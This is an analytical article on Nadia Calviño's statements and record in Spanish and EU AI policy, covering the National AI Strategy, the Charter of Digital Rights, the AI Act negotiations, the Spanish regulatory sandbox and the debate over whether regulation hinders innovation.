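# Nadia Calviño's public statements on human-centric AI, regulation and innovation

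## What was Nadia Calviño's part in Spanish and European AI policy?

Nadia Calviño is a Spanish economist and lawyer. Since January 2024 she has been president of the European Investment Bank (EIB), the bank through which the European Union lends to public and private projects. Before that she was Spain's economy minister for five and a half years, and from January 2020 to November 2023 her title also covered digital transformation, including AI. In those years the Spanish government published a national AI plan and a Charter of Digital Rights, which lists the rights people should have in the digital world, including towards AI. It also began to set up AESIA, an agency to supervise AI. During the same period, the EU was working out the AI Act, its general law on AI. Calviño called for a "humanist" AI, meaning AI developed for people's benefit and within their rights, and she said that regulation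 need not slow innovation.

Calviño did less than one might assume from her titles. The prime minister launched the national AI plan himself, and one of her deputies negotiated in Brussels.

### From competition law to the digital brief

Calviño came to AI late, after a career spent largely in economic regulation. EIB's *Nadia Calviño* (2024), a curriculum vitae based on information she supplied, lists no post before 2020 with technology in its title. She joined the senior corps of Spanish state economists in 1994 and became director general for competition ten years later. In 2006 she moved to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which drafts its laws and later proposed the AI Act. During her twelve years there, she worked on mergers and antitrust, then on financial regulation, and ran the budget department from 2014. In Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith's *First Vice President Nadia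 Calviño*, a podcast episode of June 2023, she said that working in Brussels had made her stronger "on the technical side", and that national politics was far more demanding because of the constant questioning.

| Dates | Office |
|---|---|
| September 2006 to June 2018 | European Commission official |
| June 2018 to January 2020 | Spanish minister for economy and business |
| January 2020 to November 2023 | Minister for economic affairs and digital transformation; also third vice-president of the government, then second (March 2021), then first (July 2021) |
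| November to December 2023 | First vice-president and minister for economy, trade and enterprise |
| Since 1 January 2024 | President of the European Investment Bank |

In November 2023 Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist prime minister, formed a new cabinet that kept Calviño as first vice-president but moved digital policy to a separate ministry under José Luis Escrivá. She had served in all of Sánchez's governments. Less than three weeks later, on 8 December, negotiators agreed the AI Act. That same day, her fellow EU finance ministers chose her to lead the EIB, according to *Nadia Calviño wins the backing of EU finance ministers* (2023) from La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office.

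So Calviño held the AI brief for nearly all of the Act's passage, but not at the end. In a later speech as bank president, she said that people usually focused on her role as economy and finance minister, although the digital part "took a lot of effort".

### The National AI Strategy

On 13 February 2020, a month after taking on the digital brief, she set out her plans to the economy committee of Congress, the lower house of the Spanish parliament. The 22-page text, Ministerio de Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital's *Comparecencia de la Vicepresidenta Tercera y Ministra de Asuntos Económicos* (2020), is mostly about growth, public debt and unemployment, with a few sentences on AI. The eighth of nine aims in a new digital agenda is to use AI and related technologies to strengthen the country's main industries. The first is to guarantee citizens' rights in the digital world.

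Calviño promised a national council of independent AI experts and a National AI Strategy with a clearly ethical approach. She expected to present the strategy within that half-year.

The strategy (ENIA, from its Spanish initials) came out on 2 December 2020, about five months late; the pandemic had begun in the meantime. Sánchez presented it, and La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez presents National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020) quotes nobody else and mentions Calviño only as one of three ministers who attended. But she had already put some of what he announced to Congress in February, including the Charter of Digital Rights and a Data Office under a chief data officer. This suggests that the plan came up through her ministry, even though Sánchez presented it. It does not prove that the ideas were hers, since officials write much of what ministers read out.

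The government put the strategy's cost at €600 million of public money for 2021 to 2023. The Next Tech Fund, a public-private venture capital fund, was to add to that. The 2021 national budget provided €330 million for AI and the data economy. The strategy was also one component of Spain's Recovery Plan, the programme of reforms and investments that the country financed with EU money after the pandemic.

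ENIA had 30 measures under six headings:

- research and innovation;
- digital skills, and the training and recruitment of talent;
- data platforms and computing infrastructure;
- the use of AI in business;
- the use of AI in public administration;
- an ethical and regulatory framework to protect individual and collective rights.

Most of what Calviño later talked about comes under the last heading, on ethics. The government's plans there were observatories to assess the social effects of algorithms, a national quality stamp for AI, and the Charter. But ENIA was mainly an industrial plan, and the other five headings are mostly about getting Spain to build and use AI. They include support programmes for companies, more supercomputing, a laboratory for AI in public services, a scheme to attract foreign specialists, and work on language technology, where Spain hoped to benefit from how widely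 Spanish is spoken.

Its successor was larger and came after she left office. ESMARTCITY (2024), a Spanish trade news site, reported that in May 2024 the cabinet approved a new AI strategy proposed by the new digital ministry, with €1.5 billion for 2024 and 2025. The new strategy still promised a "humanistic" AI.

### Carme Artigas and the daily work

In the same speech of February 2020, Calviño told Congress that two secretaries of state, the rank just below a minister, would share the digital work, with one handling telecommunications and digital infrastructure and the other digitalisation and AI. The AI post went to Carme Artigas, who had co-founded Synergic Partners, a data-analysis company that Telefónica bought in 2015. According to Santander's biography of her, *Carme Artigas*, she was the first person to hold the post, kept it from January 2020 to December 2023, and secured approval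 of the AI Act as lead negotiator.

Press coverage from the time supports this company biography. Table.Media's *Trilogue on the AI Act* (2023) called Artigas the Spanish chief negotiator two days before the deal. She also kept her post when digital policy changed ministries. The new ministry, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2023), named her as co-chair of the last meeting of EU telecommunications ministers under Spain's Council presidency, in December. Artigas therefore provided the continuity in Spain's work on the Act, serving under Calviño until November and under Escrivá for the final weeks.

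Calviño was the minister responsible for AI. Her ministry housed the AI work, and she answered for it in parliament and argued for it in public. These were real responsibilities, but they were different from drafting compromises on disputed articles.

### What the AI Act does

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. It regulates uses of AI according to the harm they could do, and leaves most of them alone. Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023) describes four levels of risk.

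The highest-risk category covers uses that the Act bans because they threaten people's safety, livelihoods or rights. The standard example is social scoring, in which a public authority rates people by their behaviour and treats them accordingly. The Act also bans systems that manipulate people subliminally or exploit their vulnerabilities. ESMARTCITY (2025) gives further examples from the final text, such as sorting people by race or by political, religious or sexual orientation, and inferring employees' emotions to decide on promotion or dismissal.

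High-risk systems are the next level down from banned ones. They include software that sorts job applications, marks exams, evaluates evidence for a court or assists in surgery. These systems are legal only if the developer meets specific duties, such as managing risks, documenting how the system works and making human oversight possible. Chatbots are considered limited risk and carry a lighter transparency duty, so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Spam filters and AI in video games are at the lowest level and carry no new duties.

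When Calviño said that the European rules would leave innovation free, she had in mind a law that places its heavier duties on a minority of uses. Classifying systems by use works less well for the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, which have no single use, and regulating them became the hardest point of the final negotiation.

### How the EU made it law

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then each agree on their own version of the text. Their negotiators meet with the Commission to reconcile the two versions in talks called trilogues. The member state that holds the six-month Council presidency negotiates for all the governments, within a mandate they give it. Spain held the presidency from July to December 2023.

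In the last days of the AI Act talks, on Friday 1 December, the governments' ambassadors approved a revised negotiating mandate for Spain, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*. On 5 December Artigas told reporters and ministers in Brussels that the governments had aligned their positions and left her enough room to negotiate. The trilogue opened the next day. According to Eunews, three matters were still unresolved: which systems count as high-risk, what the police may do with AI, and generative models. On generative models, Spain had proposed tiered duties for foundation models, the broadly trained systems on which other products are built. France, Germany and Italy had resisted for weeks and wanted codes of conduct instead.

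The Spanish law article *La propuesta de «Ley de Inteligencia Artificial»* dates the agreement to 8 December. Both sides had compromised. For example, Members of Parliament had wanted to ban emotion recognition at borders, in workplaces and in schools, but the final ban covers only workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Lawyers and officials then finished the text, Parliament and Council voted on it, and it entered into force in August 2024. In May 2026, the Spanish cabinet sent Congress a bill to adapt national law to the regulation (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026).

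Amendments to the AI Act go through the same process. La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026) describes a trilogue that ended early on 7 May 2026 and added new bans to the Act. Spain proposed the bans, and France supported the proposal. By then Calviño had been at the EIB for more than two years.

The country that holds the Council presidency influences the timing of negotiations and the wording of compromises, but it also has to speak for 26 other governments. The positions Artigas defended in December 2023 are therefore poor evidence of what Spain wanted for itself, and even weaker evidence of what Calviño thought.

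### The sources for her words

The two fullest records of her views on AI as a minister are the transcripts of a press conference on 23 May 2023 and of the June 2023 podcast. The podcast is good evidence of the case she wanted to make, but nobody on it challenged that case. Its host, Brad Smith, is the president of Microsoft, which produces the podcast. Microsoft sells AI systems, so the AI Act would bind it, and by Smith's account it was also among the first to sign the Charter of Digital Rights. Smith praised Calviño as someone who "gets things done". When he asked how to balance regulation and innovation, he did not question her answer and moved on to energy.

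The transcript is also rough. One of her sentences appears twice, first in a trailer and then in the conversation itself. She talks about the benefits of "business technologies" in the trailer and of "these new technologies" in the conversation. The second reading is surely right. Her speech as bank president, *President Calviño on artificial intelligence*, has similar slips, such as a "Yenista report", presumably the one by Sauli Niinistö, the former president of Finland. An argument that depends on a single word of hers is therefore unsafe.

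Calviño's statements in parliament are better documented. The speech of February 2020 is available both as the ministry's text and in the verbatim record of the Congreso de los Diputados (2020). Verbatim records also exist for later appearances, including one in March 2023 on the economy and the Recovery Plan (Congreso de los Diputados, 2023). However, she usually appeared in parliament to talk about the economy.

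Most of her other remarks on AI come from short news items and government notices, which often give only a sentence or two and omit the question that prompted them. The Diplomat in Spain, for example, reported her meeting with the American ambassador, Julissa Reynoso, during the Council presidency. Its only statement from Calviño was a post on X that listed AI regulation among the topics discussed, with semiconductors, the audiovisual sector and development finance, but didn't include what she said about it.

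Government notices are longer but partisan. The one on her EIB candidacy, which promotes the government's own candidate, credits her leadership with making Spain a "benchmark country in digital transformation". It is also labelled an unofficial translation. Calviño made many of her statements in Spanish, so where one English text uses "humanist" and another "human-centric", the difference may come from the translator.

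## What did she mean by humanist AI, and which dangers did she see?

Calviño hardly changed her wording in three years. When the government presented the National AI Strategy in December 2020, she said the work would respect an ethical and legal framework, "promoting humanist digitalisation that places people at the centre", according to Atalayar's *The development of Artificial Intelligence will have 600 million euros*. The preamble of the Charter of Digital Rights, which the government published in July 2021, ends with almost the same words. At an international conference on digital transformation, she called the meeting "la primera piedra" (the first stone) of global governance for digital transformation, as The Diplomat in Spain reported. By the press conference of 23 May 2023, she was calling AI "humanist" too, "porque pone en el centro a las personas" (because it puts people at the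 centre).

This definition adds little to the slogan. Her other remarks from those months and her ministry's papers give more detail.

Her most concrete idea was that the rights people have offline should also hold online. Gobierno de España's *Informe sobre los avances en la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), her ministry's May progress report, explains "people at the centre" this way and adds protecting children and fighting bias and discrimination. The idea is fairly conservative because it would keep existing rights in force online without creating new ones.

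She also wanted innovation to serve people and leave democracy intact. On Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith, she recalled the summer of 2020, when the pandemic had suddenly moved work and family life onto screens. She thought that was the moment to build rights and values into the new technologies, because governments that waited might find some years later that wrong decisions had weakened their societies and made citizens more vulnerable.

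Calviño argued that ethical algorithms "do not happen by accident" and that people have to design them that way. She thought programmers and engineers could not do this alone, so she wanted philosophers and "maybe historians" to work with them. She suggested historians because each country has its own values and its own ideas of how to realise them.

She did not explain what a philosopher would do in a development team, or whose view would prevail if the philosopher and the engineers disagreed. The ministry had more practical plans, including ENIA's quality stamp and a "green algorithms" programme. The stamp was now planned as voluntary for AI systems outside the high-risk category, with technical standards and self-assessment tools. The green programme would have a handbook and a certification scheme for energy-efficient AI. Neither was finished in May 2023, and both were small. The progress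 report's budget table adds up to about €640 million, of which the ethical and regulatory heading had €4.3 million. Adding the green programme and a research chair on AI and democracy, which came under other headings, brings the total to less than €10 million. Rules cost less than supercomputers, and the table leaves out the supervisory agency, but the split fits a strategy that was mainly industrial.

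### Dictatorship and the German comparison

Smith asked whether it made a difference that many Spaniards remembered living without rights. Calviño said that 40 years of dictatorship, without a constitution to protect people's rights, had made Spain "extremely vigilant" about protecting them in new technologies.

She then brought up Germany, where state surveillance had once reached into people's homes. As a result, she said, Germans protect privacy perhaps more strongly than any other Europeans. The contrast with Spain is imprecise, because Franco's regime also spied on its opponents. Still, her argument implies that two democracies can both put people at the centre and yet give privacy different weight because of their different pasts. She called the boundary between rights and technological progress "the crux of the matter" but did not say where Spain should draw it.

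### The Charter of Digital Rights

The Charter comes closest to a full statement of the idea, though Calviño did not write it. The secretary of state's office for digitalisation and AI, under Carme Artigas, launched the project in the summer of 2020 with an advisory group of 18 experts, including the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz. The office also asked the national bioethics committee, the Comité de Bioética de España, for its opinion on the draft. An open consultation that ran until December 2020 drew more than 250 contributions, according to *La Carta de Derechos Digitales* (Cotino Hueso, 2024), a chapter that a professor of constitutional law wrote for training judges.

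A footnote in the final text, La Moncloa's *Carta Derechos Digitales* (2021), records that the experts did not reach consensus on every point and did not necessarily share all the proposals.

The wording also became more cautious. In the consultation draft, *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2020), fundamental rights "are guaranteed" in the digital environment, and everyone has the same rights online and offline, subject to limits set by law. In the final version, those rights "are applicable" in digital environments, and the sentence about identical rights is omitted. The final Charter is therefore slightly weaker than Calviño's own summary of it.

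It has 28 sections, and section XXV deals with AI. Under that section, AI must take a person-centred approach, pursue the common good and do no harm. Developers must guarantee non-discrimination and provide for transparency, auditing, traceability and human oversight, with information that people can understand. Individuals may ask for a human to intervene and challenge automated decisions that affect them personally or financially.

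Other sections apply this to particular settings. Employers must tell workers' representatives about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect hiring or working conditions. Public bodies must disclose which data an AI system uses and its margin of error. An AI diagnosis may not limit a doctor's freedom of judgement.

But the preamble states that the Charter has no legal force of its own. The Charter suggests principles and policies, and existing law prevails. The last section commits the government only to adopting suitable measures within its powers.

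ESMARTCITY (2021) presented the rights concerning AI as new, but Cotino Hueso finds that statutes or court rulings had already settled most of what the charter contains. He thinks a non-binding charter was a good idea because its drafters could have been ambitious and shown legislators and courts how to fill gaps in the law. He still sees value in having the rights collected and ordered in one place. His criticism seems fair, though judges and officials did gain a usable summary.

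### How far the Charter spread

Calviño exaggerated when she told Smith that two or three years earlier "nobody was discussing this". Cotino Hueso lists a Brazilian internet law of 2014 and a French digital law of 2016, and Portugal put a digital rights charter into law in May 2021, two months before Spain's came out. However, the Brazilian law does not deal with AI, and Cotino Hueso considers the Spanish charter deeper than the Portuguese one.

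Her claim that the idea spread is stronger. She pointed to a European charter, which was the EU's 2022 declaration on digital rights and principles, and to an agreement with Latin American countries in March 2023. The agreement was the Ibero-American charter, which heads of state and government approved at their summit. Cotino Hueso has no doubt that the Spanish text influenced both, and he thinks neither goes further than it does, because dozens of countries had to accept them. In a 2025 talk published in Telos, someone who had helped design the Spanish Charter described the Ibero-American text as an extension of the Spanish approach, with more on connectivity and digital education. The speaker also said the Spanish Charter had provided a basis for Spanish laws on labour and algorithmic transparency.

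These accounts are based on similarity and timing, and one comes from a participant. The Ibero-American talks began in 2021, the year Spain finished its Charter, so Spain probably contributed content to a project that other governments also wanted. By November 2023, when twelve countries signed a declaration on AI cooperation in Madrid, La Moncloa's *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI between Europe, Latin America* (2023) was describing the Charter as an international reference.

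Work on the Charter continued after Calviño left office. An agreement published in BOE (2024), Spain's official gazette, brought universities and civil society groups into a digital rights observatory to help put the Charter into practice. In May 2026 the digital minister, Óscar López, discussed global governance with Véliz at an international meeting on digital rights in Barcelona, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública.

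### The dangers and benefits she named

Most of the dangers Calviño described were social, and many came from digital technology in general. She warned on Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith that digitalisation could deepen inequality and bias, and that older people could lose access to health care and other public services as these moved online. She said that teenagers were "suffering enormously" because of social media and that mental health problems had increased since the pandemic.

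She spoke in most detail about the absence of women from technical work. Women who stay out of these careers miss well-paid jobs and have no say in the design of the technology, so their needs go unconsidered and existing biases become more permanent. She proposed training programmes for women and visible role models, to counter the image of the programmer as a boy eating hamburgers in front of a screen.

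Calviño was also concerned about AI's energy use. She wanted more renewable power and algorithms that were "green by design". Smith recalled her telling Microsoft to bring new energy supplies if it wanted more data centres in Spain. GZERO Media reported that she raised AI's energy demand again at Davos as EIB president.

She discussed democracy and privacy more briefly. She said that technology must not endanger democratic systems, but didn't describe how it might. The ministry's progress report is more specific and mentions the manipulation and polarisation of opinion, and threats to people's safety from inaccurate results.

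She thought all this received too much attention compared with the benefits, which she called enormous. The day after the recording, she was due to visit a company in Barcelona working on precision health, which aims to fit treatment more closely to the patient. The government was funding its research and a project to make olive trees more productive. She also mentioned education. The progress report lists €50 million for five research projects in health, farming and energy, involving 78 organisations, and €105 million for AI projects at 217 companies.

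Calviño gave a fuller example at the bank. In her speech in Luxembourg, she described OroraTech, a Munich company that uses AI to analyse satellite temperature data. Combining the thermal images with weather data helps predict where a wildfire will start and how it will spread, so firefighters can act earlier. She also spoke about AI in factories and in the design of machines, from medical equipment to coffee makers.

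These are plausible uses, but she gave no measured results for any of them, and her own government or bank group had put money into the health, olive and wildfire projects. They are also tools that each do one job under expert supervision. Someone who thinks of AI mainly as tools like these has little reason to worry about losing control of it.

### Altman's nuclear comparison and the Brussels speech

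On 22 May 2023, Calviño attended Pedro Sánchez's meeting in Madrid with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. They discussed AI's economic promise and its risks to democracy and transparency, according to La Moncloa's *The President of the Government of Spain advocates guaranteeing Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Sánchez argued for a global body to supervise the technology.

At her press conference the next day, Calviño was asked about Altman's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. She listed the measures Spain had taken and said that the framework had to be global. Her answer concerned who should make the rules. National measures such as a charter or a supervisory agency are a reasonable response to biased hiring software, but they do little about a danger on the scale of nuclear war.

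Less than six months later she used a nuclear parallel herself. Opening an AI summit in Brussels on 8 November, she said that no country could steer AI in the right direction with national rules alone, and that all the major AI powers had to cooperate. ANSA, the Italian news agency, links the parallel to this call for cooperation but does not quote her exact words. She seems to have meant that AI, like nuclear technology, needs agreement between rival powers. She admitted that this would be very hard because companies and superpowers were racing each other. The Irish minister Simon Coveney made a similar point at the same event, saying that the EU could not do it alone (Euronews, 2023).

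A week earlier, Spain had signed a much darker declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain. Its 29 signatories warned of potentially "catastrophic" consequences from AI and said it was especially urgent to study the dangers, according to ALnavío. They also called for human-centred AI, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two concerns. In Brussels, Calviño welcomed the summit, but the goals she set out were prosperity, fairness and the inclusion of all citizens, according to ANSA.

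She did not discuss large-scale deaths or an AI system that its operators could no longer control, either there or on the podcast. She came closest when she told Smith that she would never be able to supervise algorithms with the technical expertise of a company like his, but that is a worry about governments losing control of companies. Her answer was to work with the companies, and she rejected a moratorium on AI.

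### Hard cases

"People at the centre" gives little guidance when people's interests conflict, because each side can claim to put people first. In Brussels, Calviño acknowledged that views differ on the right balance between security and privacy, but ANSA does not report which balance she favours.

The Charter had to settle one such dispute, over whether people may use false names online. Cotino Hueso writes that during the consultation some participants wanted full identification of users to deter hate speech and false news, while others defended anonymity. The drafters compromised by allowing pseudonyms wherever a service does not need the user's identity, as long as its design allows a court to order identification. This compromise is defensible. It relies on an old legal safeguard, the judge, and a person could accept or reject it without giving up on humanist AI.

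Elsewhere the Charter requires public bodies to reserve discretionary decisions for humans, unless other legislation allows automated ones with adequate safeguards. It also gives citizens a right to an explanation when an official departs from an automated system's proposal. This protects them against arbitrary treatment, but it may also make it easier for officials to follow the system than to overrule it.

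The government already had a case of this kind. The May 2023 progress report describes a predictive model for labour inspections and presents as its main attraction that it could open penalty proceedings. Catching employers who break the law helps workers, but an employer facing a penalty may want a human to have reviewed the file first. The report also promises humanist AI, but it does not discuss how the model fits with that promise.

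## Why did she say that regulation and innovation go together?

On Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith in June 2023, Smith told Calviño that Americans who followed the AI Act saw a natural tension between regulation and innovation, and he asked her how to get the balance right. Her reply, together with what she had said a few minutes earlier about supervising algorithms, is the fullest version of her argument. It has five steps:

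1. Halting AI, or banning particular apps, is not productive.
2. Governments should set standards as early as they can, so that companies know what to adapt to. A label could then show which products comply.
3. Only the risky kinds of AI need rules, and the duties should be proportionate, especially for small firms and start-ups.
4. Officials will never match the technical expertise of the big companies, so the two sides have to work out the detailed requirements together.
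5. Citizens can then use AI "with full trust and confidence", which is also good for the companies that sell it. Calviño called this a "win-win".

Her claim that regulation and innovation go together applies to proportionate rules with well-designed details, and she accepted that badly designed ones could "stall progress". This condition makes her claim more plausible but harder to test, because she could blame any damage on poor design. Testing it would require agreeing beforehand on what counts as proportionate, such as how many systems can carry the heavier duties or how much compliance can cost a firm of ten people, and she gave no such figures.

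Wanting standards early is also in some tension with admitting that officials lack expertise. Calviño said the government still didn't "quite know" how far its new supervisors' powers should go. Her solution was a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies and authorities test how rules apply to real systems. Lawmakers could settle the general rules first and learn the details from actual products.

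### The pause letter and the ChatGPT bans

Calviño said that "some governments or companies" had wanted to halt AI altogether. The best-known appeal of that spring came from a non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, and asked for much less. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

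The letter said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. Nine days later, Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that products already on the market could stay in use. The Spanish health and olive projects that Calviño liked to mention could therefore have carried on. The signatories also wanted new regulators dedicated to AI, and Spain was already setting one up.

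The signatories differed from Calviño mainly on timing. They wanted shared safety protocols before anyone trained a stronger model, whereas she wanted companies to keep building while authorities wrote the rules. On the podcast, she said only that stopping was unproductive, which does not address the signatories' worry that developers could not understand or reliably control their own systems.

Calviño spoke in Brussels that November of a race between companies and superpowers, according to ANSA's *Cooperation needed on AI as on nuclear says Calviño* (2023). She could have made a better argument against a moratorium from this race, because any lab or country that ignored a pause would gain ground on those that kept to it. The global rules she wanted face the same serious difficulty.

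Separately, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 under existing European privacy law and allowed it back about four weeks later. Spain's data protection agency announced an investigation into OpenAI on 13 April, according to Digital Watch's *Spain aims to introduce new regulations on AI during Council presidency*. On 26 April, Calviño said that future rules must protect privacy without stopping the development of AI, Landauro and Pinedo reported for Reuters.

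Investigating a service while it keeps running fits her preference for proportionate measures. But standards have little effect if no authority can withdraw a product that breaks them, and the AI Act bans some uses of AI. Her objection to bans makes most sense if she meant banning a whole technology.

### Four years of the sandbox

Sandboxes were already common in financial technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) describes how sandboxes work under the AI Act. The authority guides the developer through the rules and can suspend the trial if serious risks to health, safety or rights appear. A company that follows the agreed plan does not face fines.

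Spain and the Commission presented their pilot AI regulatory sandbox in Brussels in June 2022. According to the European Commission's *First regulatory sandbox on Artificial Intelligence presented* (2022), tests would begin that October and the results would be published in the second half of 2023, during Spain's Council presidency. The budget was about €4.3 million over roughly three years, paid from EU recovery funds. This was probably the entire budget under ENIA's small ethical and regulatory heading.

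The plan fell far behind schedule. When Calviño told Smith in June 2023 that "we have launched a sandbox", companies could not yet apply. The cabinet did not approve the royal decree that allowed her ministry to invite applications until November 2023, near the end of her time with the digital brief, as eSmartCity reported. The AI Act was still being negotiated, which may explain part of the delay, but the government had known that when it set the dates.

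The decree opened the trial to private companies and public bodies with AI systems on the market or in testing. It covered high-risk fields such as education, employment, critical infrastructure, policing and border control, and it set up an advisory committee of independent experts. The Commission could later use the trial's findings for its own guidelines and for technical standards.

The sandbox closed on 12 June 2026. According to *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026), the government chose 12 systems from 44 applications, and 11 of them completed the programme. Participants received training and advice on their obligations, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally received help in complying with the Act.

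The main product is a set of technical guides to the high-risk requirements, available on the website of AESIA, the supervisory agency. They are a stopgap until the official technical standards are ready. The guides are useful because a small firm required by law to make human oversight possible also needs to know what documents and tests will satisfy an inspector.

At the closing event, María González Veracruz, the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, said the sandbox had shown that it is possible to innovate while regulating, and that regulation promotes competitiveness without holding back innovation.

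A trial of eleven systems cannot show that regulation and innovation go together. The government selected the participants from volunteers and gave them expert help. The trial did not compare them with similar firms that worked without the rules or had to follow them without help. The ministry's announcement gives no figures for compliance costs or delays, and no reason why one system dropped out. Based on the 2022 budget, the state planned to spend about €360,000 for each system chosen, although the guides will serve other firms too. The trial does suggest that developers can work through the requirements with expert support, but the cost to a start-up working alone remains unknown.

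### "The right balance" on CNBC

Calviño defended the AI Act on CNBC's Squawk Box Europe in December 2023, soon after negotiators agreed on it. Some technology companies had reacted badly. According to Crónica Económica, which reported the interview in Spanish, she said that parts of the industry might not want any regulation, but that citizens expected the public sector to make sure innovation preserved human rights. She thought the law had found the right balance ("equilibrio adecuado").

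Calviño was also asked on the programme whether the rules might make it harder for European technology companies to grow and compete worldwide. She replied that the rules were proportionate for both smaller players and large platforms, and that Europe was going step by step, beginning with a duty to show when AI had created an image or a video. She also argued for a global standard and hoped that Europe would lead in setting it.

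The appeal to proportionality is only partly convincing. The Act classifies AI mainly by its use, so a five-person company that sells recruitment software can have a high-risk system just as a multinational can. Small firms get help, including through sandboxes, but this does not remove their duties.

A global standard would be a better answer to the question, because European firms would no longer bear costs that their rivals avoid. But the United States soon moved in the opposite direction, which weakened this part of her defence. Eguiluz and colleagues recount that the new administration revoked the 2023 executive order on safe AI, and that its 2025 action plan called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation".

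### What the rules cost and who shapes them

Start-ups were less confident than Calviño. Emanuela Girardi (2023) presented a survey of them in Madrid that September, in *Regulating AI in the EU and impacts on the research sector*. In the survey, which the German initiative appliedAI carried out in December 2022, 33% of the start-ups' AI products could count as high-risk, and two thirds of respondents expected the Act to harm AI innovation in Europe.

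If a third is roughly right, rules for only the risky uses would still reach a large part of the start-up sector. However, the survey recorded expectations a year before negotiators settled the text, and companies that expect to pay for a law have an incentive to predict harm from it, so I would not treat the survey as a measure of the Act's effects. It does show that firms were unsure how the Act would apply to them, and paying a lawyer to find out is expensive.

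Calviño also wanted to design the rules with companies, but officials who depend on an industry for technical knowledge may end up with rules that suit it, especially its largest firms, which can spare the staff to take part. She was making the case for cooperation to the president of one of those firms, Microsoft. In Spain, *Key policies for digitalization during the Spanish presidency*, a paper from the digital industry association Adigital, called for lawmakers to listen to the industry's concerns so that Europe would not fall behind.

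That is ordinary lobbying, and a government that refused to listen would probably write worse rules. But someone else has to be able to check what the companies say. In his essay *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación*, Pompeu Casanovas (2025), a researcher at Spain's national research council, lists controlling the behaviour of technology elites first among his preconditions for good regulation.

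The Spanish sandbox had some protection against capture, since its guides are public and the decree provided for independent advisers. The government's AI bill of May 2026 goes further and would require authorities responsible for fundamental rights to take part in every sandbox. This seems the most valuable of the three safeguards, because it brings in people whose job is to defend those affected by the system. The bill came just over two weeks before the first sandbox closed.

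### Is there a trade-off at all?

Pablo García Mexía (2025), in *IA, Europa, España y el dilema regulación-innovación*, thinks there is a dilemma between regulation and innovation. A parliamentary lawyer who also directs digital law at a large firm, he accepts that AI carries serious risks but links Europe's difficulty in catching up with the United States and China to its regulatory model. He reports that 61 of the world's 100 biggest technology companies are American, ten are Chinese and nine come from the EU. Over ten years, American and Chinese AI start-ups raised more than $860 billion, over twice as much as start-ups in all other countries combined.

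We can't learn much about the AI Act from these figures, because the funding data end in December 2024, four months after the Act entered into force and before its duties for high-risk systems applied. Older European rules, such as those on privacy, may have contributed to the gap, but we can't tell how much from the gap alone.

Calviño has since put forward another explanation for Europe's lag. In a July 2026 interview with Handelsblatt and other newspapers, which the EIB republished, she said that Europe's talent and start-ups were comparable to America's, and that the gap opened when companies needed money to grow. She blamed a shortage of investors and Europe's fragmented capital market. Handelsblatt put venture capital investment at 0.92% of GDP in the United States and 0.24% in Europe. Calviño runs a public bank that exists partly to fill such gaps, so she has an interest in this explanation.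 Still, the difference in investment is large, and it is a plausible reason for much of Europe's lag that is unrelated to AI rules.

Eguiluz and colleagues, by contrast, argue that good regulation is the foundation of innovation. They appeal to the Collingridge dilemma: society can easily change a new technology but cannot foresee its harm, and by the time the harm is obvious, change has become expensive. Calviño's case for early standards is an informal version of this argument. The paper also cites aviation, where the risk of a fatal accident fell from one in 25,000 departures in 1959 to one in 29 million as safety rules grew stricter.

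Aviation is good evidence that strict rules can coexist with a successful industry, but it doesn't show how many useful designs the rules prevented. A more basic weakness is that the paper equates innovation with responsible innovation. A harmful product therefore doesn't count as innovation, and much of the conclusion follows from the definition. Two of the paper's four authors work for the online classifieds group Adevinta, so the view has some support inside industry.

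Casanovas is more doubtful, though he sympathises with the aim. He discusses the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false one and wants the EU to enforce its rules firmly. He also cites critics who think that Europe's enthusiasm for regulation may backfire, and he doubts that the EU is currently strong enough to lecture others. Luis Bouza García, writing in the same journal issue as García Mexía, examines the dilemma as a product of Big Tech's own narrative.

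None of this refutes Calviño's conditional claim. Some firms will have to spend money and time complying with some rules, but the evidence that Europe's AI law is to blame for its position in AI is weak.

### One European law and simpler rules

Calviño kept much of the argument when she moved to the bank but put more weight on growth. She said in early 2025 at the Journée de l'Économie, an economic conference in Luxembourg, that Europe had an often overlooked advantage in AI because it was "racing as a team". In older industries, the EU had to harmonise 27 national markets with their own rules and established companies. AI was new enough for Europe to start with a single law, and a risk-based law would help start-ups grow into companies that could compete globally.

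She repeated that new technologies sooner or later "hit the wall" of public trust. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, reasoned similarly in its *Apply AI Strategy* (2026), urging Europe to make reliability and trustworthiness its defining strengths. This argument is partly a commercial bet that customers will choose the more trustworthy product, and Calviño has offered no evidence that they do.

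In the same speech she asked for simpler rules. In the bank's survey of 13,000 companies, 60% of exporting firms reported barriers from national rules, such as consumer protection standards, when they sold elsewhere in the EU. This supports her praise for a single AI law, since the companies were complaining about differences between countries. She also said that bureaucracy accounts for more than 3% of firms' costs, which is an argument for less paperwork in general.

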